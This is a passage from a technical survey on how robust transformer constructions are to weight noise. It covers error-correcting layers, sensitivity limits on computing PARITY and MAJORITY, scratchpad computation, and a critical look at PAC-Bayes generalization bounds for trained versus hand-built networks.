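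The toy calculation assumes that the rounding units are exact. They are not very sensitive to noise, but for $z = 1$, noise on their six weights changes the result by about $6\,\sigma$. The next rounding step removes this error too, as long as it stays within ⅓ when combined with the layer's other errors.

Wei and colleagues turn this into a proof for general networks. They define a correction function as one that returns the exact intended activation whenever its input lies within some radius $r$ of it. The proof then goes through the network layer by layer:

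1. A small change to the first layer's weights leaves its output within $r$ of the intended value. A correction function with exact weights would restore that value completely.

2. The correction function's own weights have changed as well, so a small error remains. Its size is proportional to the change in those weights.

3. The next layer magnifies this leftover error by at most a fixed factor. If the change to the correction weights is small enough, the result is at most $r/2$.

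4. The next layer's own changed weights add another error, also at most $r/2$. The total is within $r$, so the next correction function can start from the same position as the first.

5. At the end, the output differs from its exact value of $+1$ or $-1$ by less than 1, so its sign is correct.

The resulting lower bound on the all-layer margin depends on how much individual layers magnify errors and on the size of the activations, but not on the number of layers. It also holds when layers share weights.

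When a network simulates a Boolean circuit, which is built from simple gates such as AND and OR, each correction takes two extra ReLU layers. The depth therefore grows by a constant factor, and the width at most doubles. The six weights that round one activation have absolute values that add up to 9, so the total norm grows in proportion to the number of gates. With these corrections, the all-layer margin shrinks at most polynomially with the size of the circuit, whereas bounds that multiply the norms of the layers would deteriorate exponentially with depth.

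Transformers need a further change, because attention has to find positions. Wei and colleagues build a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, a simple model of a general computer, for up to $T$ steps. Earlier constructions encoded the step number in values as small as one over a power of $T$, and an error of that size could change the answer. Wei and colleagues instead write the step number in binary, which takes 20 entries for a million steps, each 0 or 1. To find the last time the machine wrote to a given cell, the network searches bit by bit, using a number of attention layers proportional to $\log T$. The highest attention score always exceeds the second highest by at least 1, so small errors do not change which position attention selects.

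That gap of 1 is enough because the proof uses hard attention, which reads only the position with the highest score. Wei and colleagues say their theory also covers softmax, but softmax needs a gap that grows with sequence length, which requires larger weights or activations. At 1,000 positions, the gap must be about 9.

Correction also changes how a network fails. Below the threshold, errors inside the network hardly affect the output, and the gradients of the corrected layers are close to zero. Above it, rounding increases the error, because a 0 that noise has raised to 0.7 becomes an exact 1. A test with only small values of $\sigma$ would show nearly perfect performance and would not reveal the point at which the network suddenly fails.

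The method works less well for counts. A stored fraction $k/n$ has $n + 1$ possible values spaced $1/n$ apart, so rounding it to the nearest one requires a staircase function with $n$ steps. If each step rises along a ramp a third of a step wide, the staircase has $2n$ hidden units with output weights of $\pm 3$. For a count near $n$, independent errors in the hidden units' biases add up to about $3\sigma\sqrt{2n}$, while the correction can absorb only $1/(3n)$. At $n = 100$, a typical error reaches this limit at $\sigma = 0.00008$, which makes the staircase far more sensitive to errors than the counting weight it was meant to protect.

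A circuit can compute parity without the count. For 1,024 bits, it can use a tree of two-bit parities ten levels deep, in which every value is 0 or 1. With a correction after each level, errors from different levels do not add up. The drawback is that the tree needs another level each time the input doubles in length.

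## When no construction for the function can be robust

Rounding between layers made a tree of two-bit parities robust, but the tree needs more layers as its input gets longer. If the number of layers is fixed, some functions have no construction that stays correct under weight noise on long inputs. For those functions, looking for better weights won't help, and the architecture or the task has to change.

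### What it takes for one bit to matter

A network that computes PARITY has to change its answer whenever a single bit flips. Attention makes this hard because a head averages over all positions, so one bit among $n$ normally contributes about $1/n$ of the average. Flipping a bit then moves the logit by only about $1/n$, unless something in the network, such as large attention scores or layer normalization, compensates for that factor.

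Hahn and Rofin prove how much of the two a function requires. They write the answers as $+1$ and $-1$ and define the sensitivity of a function $f$ at a string $x$ as

$$s(x,f) = \frac14 \sum_{i=1}^n \big(f(x) - f(x^{\oplus i})\big)^2 .$$

Its mean over all strings is the average sensitivity $\operatorname{as}_n(f)$, which this definition extends to outputs between $-1$ and $1$. For a transformer with $H$ heads per layer, all but a fraction $H/n^2$ of strings satisfy

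$$\frac{s(x,f)}{C\sqrt{n\log n}} \;\le\; \text{Blowup}(x)^2 + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \text{Blowup}(x^{\oplus i})^2 ,$$

where Blowup is the layer-norm blowup and $C$ grows with the size of the weights. Averaging over all strings gives

$$C\cdot \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{Blowup}(x)^2\big] \;\ge\; \frac{\operatorname{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}.$$

For PARITY, the right-hand side is about $\sqrt{n/\log n}$, which is about 12 for inputs of a thousand bits and 270 for inputs of a million. So either the weights or the magnification must grow as inputs get longer.

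The constant $C$ contains a factor that is exponential in the size of the attention matrices $K^\top Q$, but only from the second layer onward. First-layer scores can be as large as one likes, because a large score rarely gives many bits a strong influence at once. Hahn and Rofin illustrate this with a head that detects whether the input contains any 1. It gives ones a score of $\log n$ and zeros a score of $-\log n$. On a string of all zeros, any bit that is flipped attracts nearly all the attention, so every bit has a strong influence. A typical string already has about $n/2$ ones sharing the attention, and one more hardly changes the average. This is why the first inequality holds for most strings but not for all.

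In later layers, large scores can replace magnification. Suppose one position holds $+1/n$ for even strings and $-1/n$ for odd ones, and another position holds the negative of that value. A further attention layer that multiplies these values by $n^2$ in its scores will attend almost entirely to one position or the other, depending on the parity. If the two positions also carry different labels, the head's output separates even strings from odd ones by a large margin.

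### Noise limits the magnification

The second main theorem of Hahn and Rofin concerns what happens when the weights change. Let $T_\theta$ be a transformer with outputs between $-1$ and $1$, and let $\Delta$ be a change of length $\rho$ in a random direction. If the width $d$ is more than 12 times the number of layers $L$, then

$$\lim_{\rho\to0}\;\liminf_{n\to\infty}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\Delta}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\big)^2 \;\ge\; \liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac{\operatorname{as}_n(T_\theta)}{2n} - L\,e^{-\Omega(d)} .$$

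The last term shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. The factor of 2 disappears if the outputs are exactly $\pm1$. For PARITY in a wide network, the right-hand side is close to 1, however small the perturbation is.

The proof follows the noise on the biases just before each layer normalization:

1. This noise adds the same random vector to the activation at every position. Normalization can magnify strongly only if the entries of the resulting vector are nearly equal, so the noise would have to almost exactly cancel the differences between the entries at some position.

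2. In $d$ dimensions that is very unlikely. The chance of landing within a small distance $r$ of the required vector shrinks roughly as $r^{d-1}$. The argument has to cover $n$ positions on the string and on its $n$ neighbors, but for large $d$ the chance shrinks faster than these roughly $n^2$ cases accumulate.

3. With high probability, each layer therefore magnifies by at most about $n^{3/d}$, and the squared blowup over $L$ layers is at most about $n^{6L/d}$.

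4. By the first inequality, the sensitivity of the perturbed network is at most of order $n^{1/2+6L/d}\sqrt{\log n}$. This grows more slowly than $n$ if $6L/d$ is below ½, which is where the condition $d > 12L$ comes from.

5. A function whose sensitivity is proportional to $n$ has much of its Fourier expansion in components of high degree. The perturbed network has almost nothing there, so the two must differ substantially on average.

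A mean squared change of 1 does not by itself show that the answers are wrong. Shrinking every output from $\pm1$ toward zero would produce the same number and leave all the signs intact. A fixed margin $\xi$ rules this out. Suppose the perturbed network is right with that margin on a share $p$ of all strings. A random string and a random neighbor are then both right with probability at least $2p-1$, and each such pair has outputs at least $2\xi$ apart, so

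$$\frac{\operatorname{as}_n(T_{\theta+\Delta})}{n} \ge \xi^2(2p-1).$$

For nearly all draws of noise, the left-hand side tends to zero as strings get longer, so the share $p$ cannot stay above one half. A network that always answers "yes" achieves a share of one half.

Large models easily meet the width condition. Hahn and Rofin give the example of LLaMA 7B, which has $d = 4096$ and 32 layers and needs only $d > 384$. The condition excludes Chiang and Cholak's normalized PARITY transformer, which has 18 entries and three layers, but the theorem would apply if 19 unused entries were added.

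The order of limits is harder to satisfy in practice, because the theorem does not specify the length at which a given perturbation becomes harmful. The proof allows a rough estimate of that length. With noise of $\sigma = 0.02$, the standard deviation at each normalization cannot fall much below 0.02, so two layers magnify by at most about $50^2 = 2{,}500$. Even if $C$ were 1, the inequality would rule out PARITY only beyond about $10^{15}$ bits. For $d = 128$ and a second-layer attention matrix of norm 1, the exponential factor in $C$ is about $10^{222}$.

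Real constructions fail at much shorter lengths. Before its final normalization, the signal in Chiang and Cholak's network is about $1.5/N^2$, so at nine positions it is no larger than noise of 0.02 on a single bias. The theorem shows that every construction fails in the limit of long inputs, but finding how much noise one tolerates at a particular length still takes the calculations and trials described earlier.

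### No bound for MAJORITY or FIRST

The average sensitivity divided by $n$ is about $0.8/\sqrt n$ for MAJORITY and $1/n$ for FIRST. Both tend to zero, so Hahn and Rofin's theorem allows a perturbation to have no effect on either function, but that does not prove that a robust construction exists.

The one-layer construction for MAJORITY is also fragile in the same order of limits, because a counting weight that is 2% too small makes it output "no" for nearly every long random string. If layer normalization had stretched its outputs to $\pm1$, half of them would change by 2, giving a mean squared change of 2, which is twice the lower bound for PARITY.

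Their first inequality does reveal a problem near the threshold. On a string with equal numbers of zeros and ones, $n/2$ of the possible single-bit flips change the answer, so for bounded weights the blowup on that string or its neighbors must grow at least as fast as $(n/\log n)^{1/4}$. Such strings make up only about $0.8/\sqrt n$ of the total, too few to affect the average.

Hahn and Rofin use a fact well known in circuit theory to show that PARITY can be built from two nested majorities. The first majority marks each 1 for which more than half of all the 1s are at or before it. The second checks whether more than half of the 1s are marked, which is true exactly when the number of 1s is odd. For example, the last three of five 1s are marked, but only the last two of four. Each majority has a sensitivity of order $\sqrt n$, and nesting them multiplies their sensitivities, giving order $n$.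 So even if each part of a construction is tolerable on average, a tester still has to test the parts together.

### Sensitivity profiles

An average can hide how sensitivity varies among strings. Kövér and colleagues use the whole distribution, the sensitivity profile, which gives the number of strings at each sensitivity from 0 to $n$. At a length of 20 bits, the three functions have very different profiles:

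| Function | Strings with sensitivity 0 | Remaining strings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | 0 | 1,048,576 with sensitivity 20 | 20 |
| FIRST | 0 | 1,048,576 with sensitivity 1 | 1 |
| MAJORITY | 695,860 | 184,756 with sensitivity 10 and 167,960 with sensitivity 11 | 3.5 |

The first column is what matters in their theorems. They assume that all weights lie in a bounded region and that a correct answer needs a fixed margin $\xi$. The argument depends on whether the constant $\varepsilon$ in layer normalization is positive or zero.

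When $\varepsilon$ is positive, the blowup is at most $(1+1/\sqrt\varepsilon)^L$, so flipping one bit moves the logit by at most $K/n$, where $K$ depends on the architecture, $\varepsilon$ and the bounds on the weights. If the flip changes the right answer, the logit must move by at least $2\xi$, which is impossible once $n$ exceeds $K/(2\xi)$. Therefore, no fixed weights can recognize a function at all lengths unless it is constant on long strings.

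The stability that such a network has against weight changes also limits what it can compute. Take two functions that differ on some string. Weights for the first and weights for the second must produce logits at least $2\xi$ apart on that string. If a weight change of length $r$ moves the logit by at most $K'r$, the two sets of weights are at least $2\xi/K'$ apart. Balls of radius $\xi/K'$ around them do not overlap, and only so many such balls fit in a bounded region. For $M$ weights in a region of diameter $D$, the number of functions is at most

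$$\left(1 + \frac{K' D}{\xi}\right)^M,$$

whatever the length of the input. With 10,000 weights and a ratio $K'D/\xi$ of one million, that is about $10^{60{,}000}$ functions. There are about $10^{315{,}000}$ Boolean functions of 20 bits.

When $\varepsilon$ is zero, the blowup is unbounded and PARITY can be computed at every length, so the remaining question is how much of the weight space such solutions occupy. Kövér and colleagues start with a perturbation lemma, which adds independent uniform noise to each weight of an arbitrary model and considers a fixed long string. If $d$ is more than about $4L$, then with a probability that approaches 1 as $n$ grows, no single bit flip changes the logit on that string by more than about $n^{\zeta-1}$, for some $\zeta$ below 1. For large $n$ this change is smaller than any fixed margin, so at that margin the output on the string is not sensitive to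 any of its bits.

They then cover the parameter space with small cubes and apply the lemma in each. The result is that almost all weights give a network with at least

$$n^{\frac{d-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity 0 at every sufficiently large $n$. PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, so the weights that recognize either function at all lengths form a set of measure zero.

A set of measure zero can still contain solutions, just as a line in a plane has no area but contains points. A point drawn at random from the plane lands on the line with probability zero. Adding Gaussian noise to a correct construction also draws the weights at random, so however small $\sigma$ is, the perturbed network will, with probability 1, fail at the fixed margin on all sufficiently long inputs.

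This guarantee, too, holds only for sufficiently large lengths, and the threshold can be high. For $d=128$ and two layers, the formula gives about $3 \times 10^{53}$ insensitive strings at length 100, but only about $10^{30}$ strings of that length exist. The guarantee for that architecture cannot begin before length 206.

### Random and trained networks at length 100

Kövér and colleagues measured the profiles of randomly initialized transformers to see whether the low-sensitivity bias also appears at practical lengths. They initialized 500 networks in each of four standard ways, with two to six layers, and sampled strings of 100 bits. With all four methods, the vast majority of strings had sensitivity at or near 0. The networks used a small positive $\varepsilon$, so the experiment does not directly test the theorem for $\varepsilon=0$, although the perturbation lemma holds in both cases.

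The bias does not simply reflect what most Boolean functions look like. In a function chosen uniformly at random, a typical string has sensitivity about $n/2$. A given string has sensitivity 0 with probability $2^{-n}$, so the expected number of such strings among all $2^n$ is 1, and the chance of having at least one is about 63%.

They also trained transformers on 10,000 strings of the same length. All the networks trained on FIRST and MAJORITY learned their function perfectly and had the correct sensitivities, 1 for FIRST and 0 or about 50 for MAJORITY. Networks trained on PARITY had more high-sensitivity strings than random networks but did not reach the correct profile. The measurements suggest that the number of insensitive strings in random networks grows exponentially with length, much faster than the proven polynomial rate.

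### Why FIRST can still be learned

The theorem rules out FIRST in the limit, yet every network trained on it at length 100 succeeded. Chiang and Cholak's construction for FIRST shows how both can be true. Its margin shrinks with length, but with an attention score of $c$ on the first bit, it stays above 0.1 up to about $4e^c$ bits:

| Score on the first bit | Longest input with a margin of 0.1 |
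|---|---|
| 5 | about 590 bits |
| 10 | about 88,000 bits |
| 20 | about 1.9 billion bits |

Any fixed score fails on long enough inputs, as the theorem implies, but the length at which it fails grows exponentially with the score. An ordinary trained network can therefore handle FIRST at any input length likely to occur in practice.

Kövér and colleagues' theorem does not cover Chiang and Cholak's remedy of multiplying the attention scores by $\log n$, because the effective weights no longer stay in a bounded region. Hahn and Rofin's theorem still applies when this scaling is in the first layer, because their constant $C$ does not include first-layer scores. This explains why the two papers differ on FIRST, and it also means that logarithmic scaling in the first layer cannot make a construction for PARITY robust.

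### Can MAJORITY occupy a positive volume?

MAJORITY has exponentially many strings of sensitivity 0, so the counting argument does not rule it out. From this and their trained networks, Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the set of weights that recognize MAJORITY with a fixed margin has positive measure.

On the worst strings of length $n$, the one-layer construction stays correct only if the error in its counting weight is at most about $1/n$. This limit shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so only the exact weight works at every length.

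Their own perturbation result seems to extend this from one construction to all of them. For each even $n$, pick one string with equal numbers of zeros and ones. The right answer is "no", and flipping any zero changes it to "yes", so the flip must move the logit of a network that recognizes MAJORITY by at least $2\xi$. If $d$ exceeds about $4L$, the probability that random weights allow a jump of this size on the chosen string tends to zero as $n$ grows. Weights that recognize MAJORITY at every length must allow the jump at every even $n$, so the set of such weights has measure zero. The argument uses only one sensitive string per length, so it would also apply to any other function whose answer keeps depending on single bits as inputs get longer, however many insensitive strings the function has.

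Successful training at length 100 does not contradict this. At a single length, the region of correct weights has positive volume even for PARITY, as long as some weights classify every string with a margin and the output changes continuously around them. The functions differ in how quickly this region shrinks as length grows. At a million bits, a network that only has to be right on most strings can tolerate a counting error about a thousand times larger for MAJORITY than for PARITY.

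### Networks the theorems do not cover

Both sets of theorems assume that activations, including positional encodings, stay bounded. They do not cover Kozachinskiy and colleagues' PARITY transformer, because its encodings grow without limit, yet it is still very sensitive to errors in its count. The fact that the theorems do not cover a construction is therefore not evidence that it is robust.

The theorems also do not cover causal masking, which most language models use. They concern encoders, in which every position sees the whole input, whereas a masked position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. With a mask, position 5 averages over only five symbols, so the first few bits have a large influence on it. The argument that attention reduces each bit's influence to about $1/n$ therefore does not carry over directly, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether masked transformers have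 different limits.

They also note that their theorems describe the loss around a solution, not the path training takes. An optimizer may reach a sharp minimum, as it did in their PARITY runs on inputs of up to 30 bits, or fail to find a flat one that exists.

Language models represent their inputs as real-valued vectors rather than bits. Haris, Zhang and Yoshida (2026), in *Noise Stability of Transformer Models*, argue that average sensitivity extends poorly to such inputs and gives loose estimates for language models. They propose a measure that adds noise to all inputs at once. For the language model RoBERTa, average sensitivity gave an upper bound of 0.19 on the share of the Fourier expansion at degree 15 and above, while their measure gave 0.02. Both measures concern noise on inputs, so neither replaces a test with perturbed weights.

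### Computing in steps

The theorems also hold the number of computation steps fixed while the input grows. A network can avoid this limit by writing intermediate results to a scratchpad and reading them back. For PARITY, it writes the parity of the first $i$ bits at step $i$:

$$t_i = x_i \oplus t_{i-1}, \qquad t_0 = 0,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they agree. Each step depends on only two bits, the next input bit and the last result, so its sensitivity is 2 at any length. The whole task is as sensitive as before, but no single pass through the network has to be. Hahn and Rofin prove the same for any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and has a fixed number of possible states. The next state depends only on the current state and the next symbol, and encoding those takes a fixed number of bits.

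They tested this with a small encoder-decoder transformer with two layers and 32-entry vectors, trained to write out the running parities. The sharpness stayed low even at around 300 bits and showed no clear increase with length.

Writing a result as a discrete 0 or 1 corrects small errors, as rounding between layers does. But an error large enough to change the written bit reverses all later parities until a second error cancels it. If each of 300 steps had an independent 0.01% probability of failing, the final answer would be wrong about 3% of the time. Weight noise is the same at every step, so a perturbed network's failures may not be independent, and a tester should run the whole sequence.

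Low sensitivity at each step does not guarantee robustness either. The transformer still has to find two particular positions among many each time, and the measure-zero result of Kövér and colleagues applies to the parity of two fixed bits. As with FIRST, attention scores that grow with $\log n$ can postpone or prevent the failure.

Lintilhac and Shaikh give a bound on generalization error, the error on inputs outside the training set, for networks that compute PARITY. They report that the bound grows linearly with input length if the network writes out its steps, known as a chain of thought, and exponentially if it does not.

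Their construction shows that a linear rate can come from splitting a parity into two-bit steps. Their bound on the squared gradient, a measure of sharpness, grows with the cube of the length for a single pass, while the total over two-bit steps grows in proportion to the number of steps. For a parity of 20 bits, the bound is about 1.08 million in one pass. Each two-bit step has a bound of 1,556, so 20 steps add up to about 31,000.

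A cubic rate is far from exponential. In their general theorem, the terms for the exact construction's norm and sharpness grow only polynomially. Exponential growth would therefore have to come from the loosely bounded remainder, which covers how the curvature changes under noise. Both rates are upper bounds, so the gap between them does not prove that PARITY is exponentially harder to learn without intermediate steps.

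## From a robust construction to a claim about learned weights

Lintilhac and Shaikh's bounds for PARITY describe networks that come out of training, yet the norm and sharpness in those bounds belong to weights that nobody trained. Getting from one to the other takes three premises:

1. A construction $\theta^*$ computes the target function with a small norm and low sharpness.
2. Training ends at an interpolator $\hat\theta$, a set of weights with zero loss on the training data, whose norm and sharpness are no greater than those of $\theta^*$. This is the domination assumption.
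3. Weights with low training loss, a small norm and low sharpness also have low loss on new inputs, at least on average over noise in the weights.

If all three hold, the construction alone is enough to compute a limit on the trained network's error, even if the trained network works quite differently. Lintilhac and Shaikh suggest repeating the argument for other tasks with a known construction, such as a RASP program or a transformer that recognizes balanced brackets. The gradient calculations support the existence of a suitable construction, and PAC-Bayes theory extends the argument to new inputs, but the domination assumption is unproven.

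### How PAC-Bayes limits the error on new inputs

A network's loss on its training examples usually understates its loss on new ones, because training fits the weights to those examples. PAC-Bayes theory, which McAllester introduced in 1998, gives an upper bound on the difference. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".

In the setup that *Mixtures of Transparent Local Models* (2026) describes, a learning algorithm receives training examples and a *prior* $P$, a probability distribution over predictors. It returns another distribution, the *posterior* $Q$. The posterior may depend on the training examples, but the prior may not. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

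$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\left[\ln\frac{Q(\theta)}{P(\theta)}\right]$$

It is zero if the two are equal, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on weights that $P$ considers unlikely.

Ordinary training produces a single set of weights, so someone has to turn it into a distribution. Lintilhac and Shaikh follow earlier work by Neyshabur and colleagues and add Gaussian noise of size $\sigma$ to the trained weights. Their prior is a Gaussian with the same $\sigma$, centered on zero. The divergence then has a simple form:

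$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = \frac{\|\hat\theta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The choice of $\sigma$ is therefore a trade-off. Increasing it specifies the weights less precisely, which makes the divergence smaller, but the added noise makes the network's answers worse. Flat solutions tolerate a larger $\sigma$, so they get a better bound.

The proof needs a condition on the loss, because a few rare inputs with enormous losses could escape any finite sample. A loss is *sub-Gaussian* with constant $\Sigma$ if its deviations from the mean are no more extreme than those of a normal variable with standard deviation $\Sigma$. Write $L$ for the average loss over all inputs and $\hat L$ for the average over $N$ training examples. The proof then has three steps:

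1. Fix some weights before looking at the data. For any $\lambda > 0$, the gap $g = L - \hat L$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda g} \le e^{\lambda^2\Sigma^2/2N}$, where the expectation is over the choice of training set.

2. Average over weights from the prior. The inequality still holds, because the prior does not depend on the data. By Markov's inequality, the average over the prior of $e^{\lambda g - \lambda^2\Sigma^2/2N}$ is at most $1/\delta$ with probability at least $1-\delta$.

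3. Switch from the prior to the posterior. For any function $h$ of the weights, $\mathbb{E}_Q h \le \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln \mathbb{E}_P e^h$. Taking $h = \lambda g - \lambda^2\Sigma^2/2N$ and dividing by $\lambda$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_Q L \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_Q \hat L + \frac{\lambda\Sigma^2}{2N} + \frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda}.$$

The last step holds for every posterior at once, so the learner is free to choose one after seeing the data.

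### Lintilhac and Shaikh's theorem

Theorem 2 of Lintilhac and Shaikh combines this inequality with the construction. Suppose the target has at most $n$ components of degree $D$, the learner reaches zero training loss, and the domination assumption holds. Then, for any fixed $\sigma$, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\Delta}\,L(\hat\theta+\Delta) \;\le\; \sigma^2\Big(G + \tfrac12 R(\sigma)\Big) + 2\sqrt{\frac{\Sigma^2}{2N}\left(\frac{B}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac1\delta\right)} .$$

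$G$ bounds the construction's squared gradient, $R(\sigma)$ is the remainder for noise of finite size, and $B$ bounds the construction's squared norm. The square root comes from choosing the best $\lambda$.

$G$ does not depend on the input length $n$, and $B$ depends on it only through $\log^2 n$. So if the remainder stayed small, the number of examples needed would grow very slowly with length. In the earlier version by Lintilhac and colleagues, $B$ also had a term proportional to the number of idle positions, because each one needed a large attention score on the end marker. The later construction removes that term by having idle positions attend evenly to everything.

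The theorem limits the average loss of noisy copies of the network on inputs from the same distribution as the training examples. It does not cover strings longer than those in that distribution, and a low average still allows large errors on a few strings.

### A bound for ten pairs of bits

Lintilhac and Shaikh work out an example with 20 bits split into ten pairs. The target is a weighted sum of the ten parities, so $D = 2$ and $\omega = 10$. They take one million training examples, $\Sigma = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. Their formulas give $G = 15{,}524$ and $B \approx 1{,}304$.

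The term $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only 3, which is negligible next to $B/2\sigma^2$. Without the remainder, the bound is therefore almost exactly

$$G\sigma^2 + \frac{\Sigma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{B}{N}} \;=\; 15{,}524\,\sigma^2 + \frac{0.000361}{\sigma}.$$

At $\sigma = 0.001$ the two terms are 0.016 and 0.361, and at $\sigma = 0.005$ they are 0.388 and 0.072. Their sum is smallest at $\sigma = 0.00227$, where the terms are 0.080 and 0.159, for a total of 0.239. Adding the measured remainder raises the total to 0.327.

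For comparison, Lintilhac and Shaikh evaluate a bound by Edelman and colleagues that depends on the norms of the weight matrices but not on sharpness. It is about 1.01 for the same function and number of examples. The comparison is rough because an unspecified constant factor is set to 1. The norm-based bound shrinks faster with more data, as $N^{-1/2}$ instead of $N^{-1/3}$, and would become the tighter of the two at around 20 billion examples.

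Minimizing over $\sigma$ gives a formula that shows how much each ingredient matters:

$$3\left(\frac{G\,\Sigma^2 B}{4N}\right)^{1/3}$$

The bound depends heavily on $\Sigma$. Lintilhac and Shaikh estimated $\Sigma$ from the validation losses of trained networks, found values from 0.01 to 0.1, and used 0.01. Using 0.1 instead raises the bound from 0.239 to 1.11, slightly worse than the norm-based figure. Only a small $\Sigma$ can offset the divergence, which at the best $\sigma$ is about 127 million, or 127 per training example. McAllester's original bound, for losses between 0 and 1, has no $\Sigma$. With the same $G$ and $B$ and the best $\sigma$, it gives about 3.2.

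The theorem's use of $\Sigma$ also has a gap. *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) defines the sub-Gaussian condition for predictors drawn from the prior, as the proof above requires, but Theorem 2 imposes it only on the learned weights. Under this prior, nearly all weights are close to zero and the network's output is close to zero, so its loss on a string is about $f(x)^2$. If the ten coefficients are equal and their squares sum to 1, that loss has a standard deviation of about 1.6 across strings, 160 times the value of $\Sigma$ in the example.

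The proof can be repaired by excluding from the average over the prior all weights that violate the condition. The condition must then hold for nearly all noisy copies of the trained network, which measurements on networks without noise do not establish. At the best $\sigma$, the bound allows the noisy copies an average training loss of 0.08, eight times $\Sigma$, so their losses could easily vary by more than 0.01.

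### When is the bound informative?

Lintilhac and Shaikh trained their networks on 8,192 examples and plotted the bound for that number. For the ten pairs, the formula then gives 1.19, even without the remainder. The paper calls its bound "non-vacuous", meaning that it rules something out, but whether it does depends on the standard used.

In the earlier version, Lintilhac and colleagues apply two tests to their bound. The first is that it should be below 1, and they increased the number of examples until it was. The value 1.19 narrowly fails this test. The second is that the bound should need fewer examples than there are possible inputs, since a learner that has seen every input can memorize the answers. At length 50 they needed $10^{15}$ examples, which is fewer than the about $1.13 \times 10^{15}$ possible strings.

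There are only 1,048,576 strings of length 20, so the case with one million training examples uses almost as many examples as there are strings. With the two billion examples that the fully analytic bound needs, each string would appear about 1,900 times.

A threshold of 1 means little for a squared loss, because the scale of the target is arbitrary. It is more useful to compare the bound with the loss of a network that ignores its input and always outputs the target's average. Each parity is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is ¼, and different parities are uncorrelated. The constant answer therefore has a loss of

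$$\operatorname{Var}(f) = \frac14\sum_{t=1}^{\omega} c_t^2 \le \frac14,$$

because the theorem assumes that the squared coefficients add up to at most 1.

| Ten pairs of bits, 20 bits in total | Limit on the loss |
|---|---|
| One million examples, without the remainder | 0.239 |
| The same, with the measured remainder | 0.327 |
| The same, without the remainder but with Σ = 0.1 | 1.11 |
| 8,192 examples, without the remainder | 1.19 |
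| Edelman and colleagues, one million examples | 1.01 |
| Edelman and colleagues, 8,192 examples | 9.7 |
| Always giving the average answer | at most 0.25 |

By this measure, the bound of 0.239 is barely informative, and the complete figure of 0.327 is uninformative. With 8,192 examples and no remainder, the formula gives a value below 0.25 for only the simplest of the 20 classes of functions in the experiments, which has a single component of degree 1 and a value of 0.14. The highest value is 6.0, for twenty components of degree 5.

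These numbers could improve without new theory. Correcting the published norm formula raises the bound from 0.239 to 0.257, but then rescaling the feedforward weights by a factor of about 3.4 lowers it to 0.13, not counting the remainder. So a weak bound may be due as much to a poor choice of scale as to a limit of the method.

### Comparing hard-coded and trained networks

Lintilhac and Shaikh tested the domination assumption by measuring hand-built and trained transformers on the same functions. They generated 11 random functions for each combination of degree (1 to 5) and number of components (1, 7, 14 or 20). For each function, they wrote the construction in code and also trained a transformer with two layers, one head per layer and no layer normalization. They trained it on 8,192 random 20-bit strings until the training loss fell below 0.02.

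The trained networks had roughly two orders of magnitude lower sharpness, measured by the trace of the loss Hessian on the training set, and roughly two orders of magnitude smaller norms than the hand-built ones. This was true for every degree and number of components, so the domination assumption held by a wide margin in these tests.

The reported hundredfold difference in norm is probably a difference in squared norm. For ten pairs, the construction's norm is about 36, and a hundredth of that is 0.36. Without layer normalization, weights that small could hardly produce outputs of the right size, because the signal has to pass through several matrices. A squared norm of 13 instead of 1,304 is more plausible, though domination holds on either reading.

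The trained networks were also larger, with 51-entry vectors and 128 hidden units, whereas the construction needs 22-entry vectors and between 8 and 24 hidden units. This difference does not undermine the result for the larger network, because padding the construction with zeros to the same size would leave its norm unchanged, and the extra weights could only add to its squared gradient. The comparison is weaker evidence about trained networks of the construction's own size. Lintilhac and Shaikh confirmed that such small networks could learn the simpler functions, but chose the larger size because it converged much faster.

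There are gaps in the test as well. When training failed on a function of degree 5, the researchers drew a new function, so the results leave out the cases where optimization was hardest. A training loss of up to 0.02 is also not zero, as the theorem requires. And they compared sharpness at the exact weights, while the assumption concerns average sharpness after noise. For a smooth loss, the link between the two is simple, because the expected loss rises with $\sigma^2$ at a rate of half the average trace:

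$$\frac{d}{d(\sigma^2)}\,\mathbb{E}_\Delta \hat L(\theta+\Delta) = \frac12\,\mathbb{E}_\Delta \operatorname{tr}\nabla^2\hat L(\theta+\Delta)$$

If the trained network has a lower average trace at every noise level up to $\sigma$, its expected loss under noise is lower. It would be easier to test this directly by adding the same noise to both networks and comparing their expected losses, which the PAC-Bayes inequality uses.

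In the same networks, the generalization gap, the difference between the loss on new strings and on training strings, grew faster than linearly with the degree, and faster still when the function had more components. The bound grows in a similar way. This supports the theory only modestly, because almost any complexity measure that increases with degree and number of components would predict the same trend.

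In a separate experiment, Lintilhac and Shaikh examined whether trained networks resembled the construction. They used a smaller model of about 1,000 weights, with a single number passing through the feedforward layer and a linear map in place of the second attention layer. Usually, some rows of the learned attention matrix picked out the bits of individual components. In one network, two rows matched the bit sets {9, 14, 17} and {3, 8, 11}, and the feedforward layer had learned an oscillating function like the construction's lookup table. But they write that such close matches are rare and that learned solutions often differ in kind from the construction, even though the simplified model made a match easier to find.

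The inference does not require the trained network to match the construction, but the large difference in sharpness shows how little we can learn about the trained network from the construction. If the trained network's sharpness and squared norm are both a hundred times lower than the construction's, the bound shrinks by a factor of about 22. For ten pairs and 8,192 examples, it would drop from 1.19 to about 0.055, plus the training loss and a remainder for the trained weights. Once the network is trained, measuring its sharpness and norm can give a much better bound. The construction is useful mainly before training, when only the degree and number of components are known.

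### Domination does not follow from the training objective

Instead of analyzing a real optimizer, the theorem describes an idealized learner. As Lintilhac and colleagues define it, the learner chooses weights that minimize

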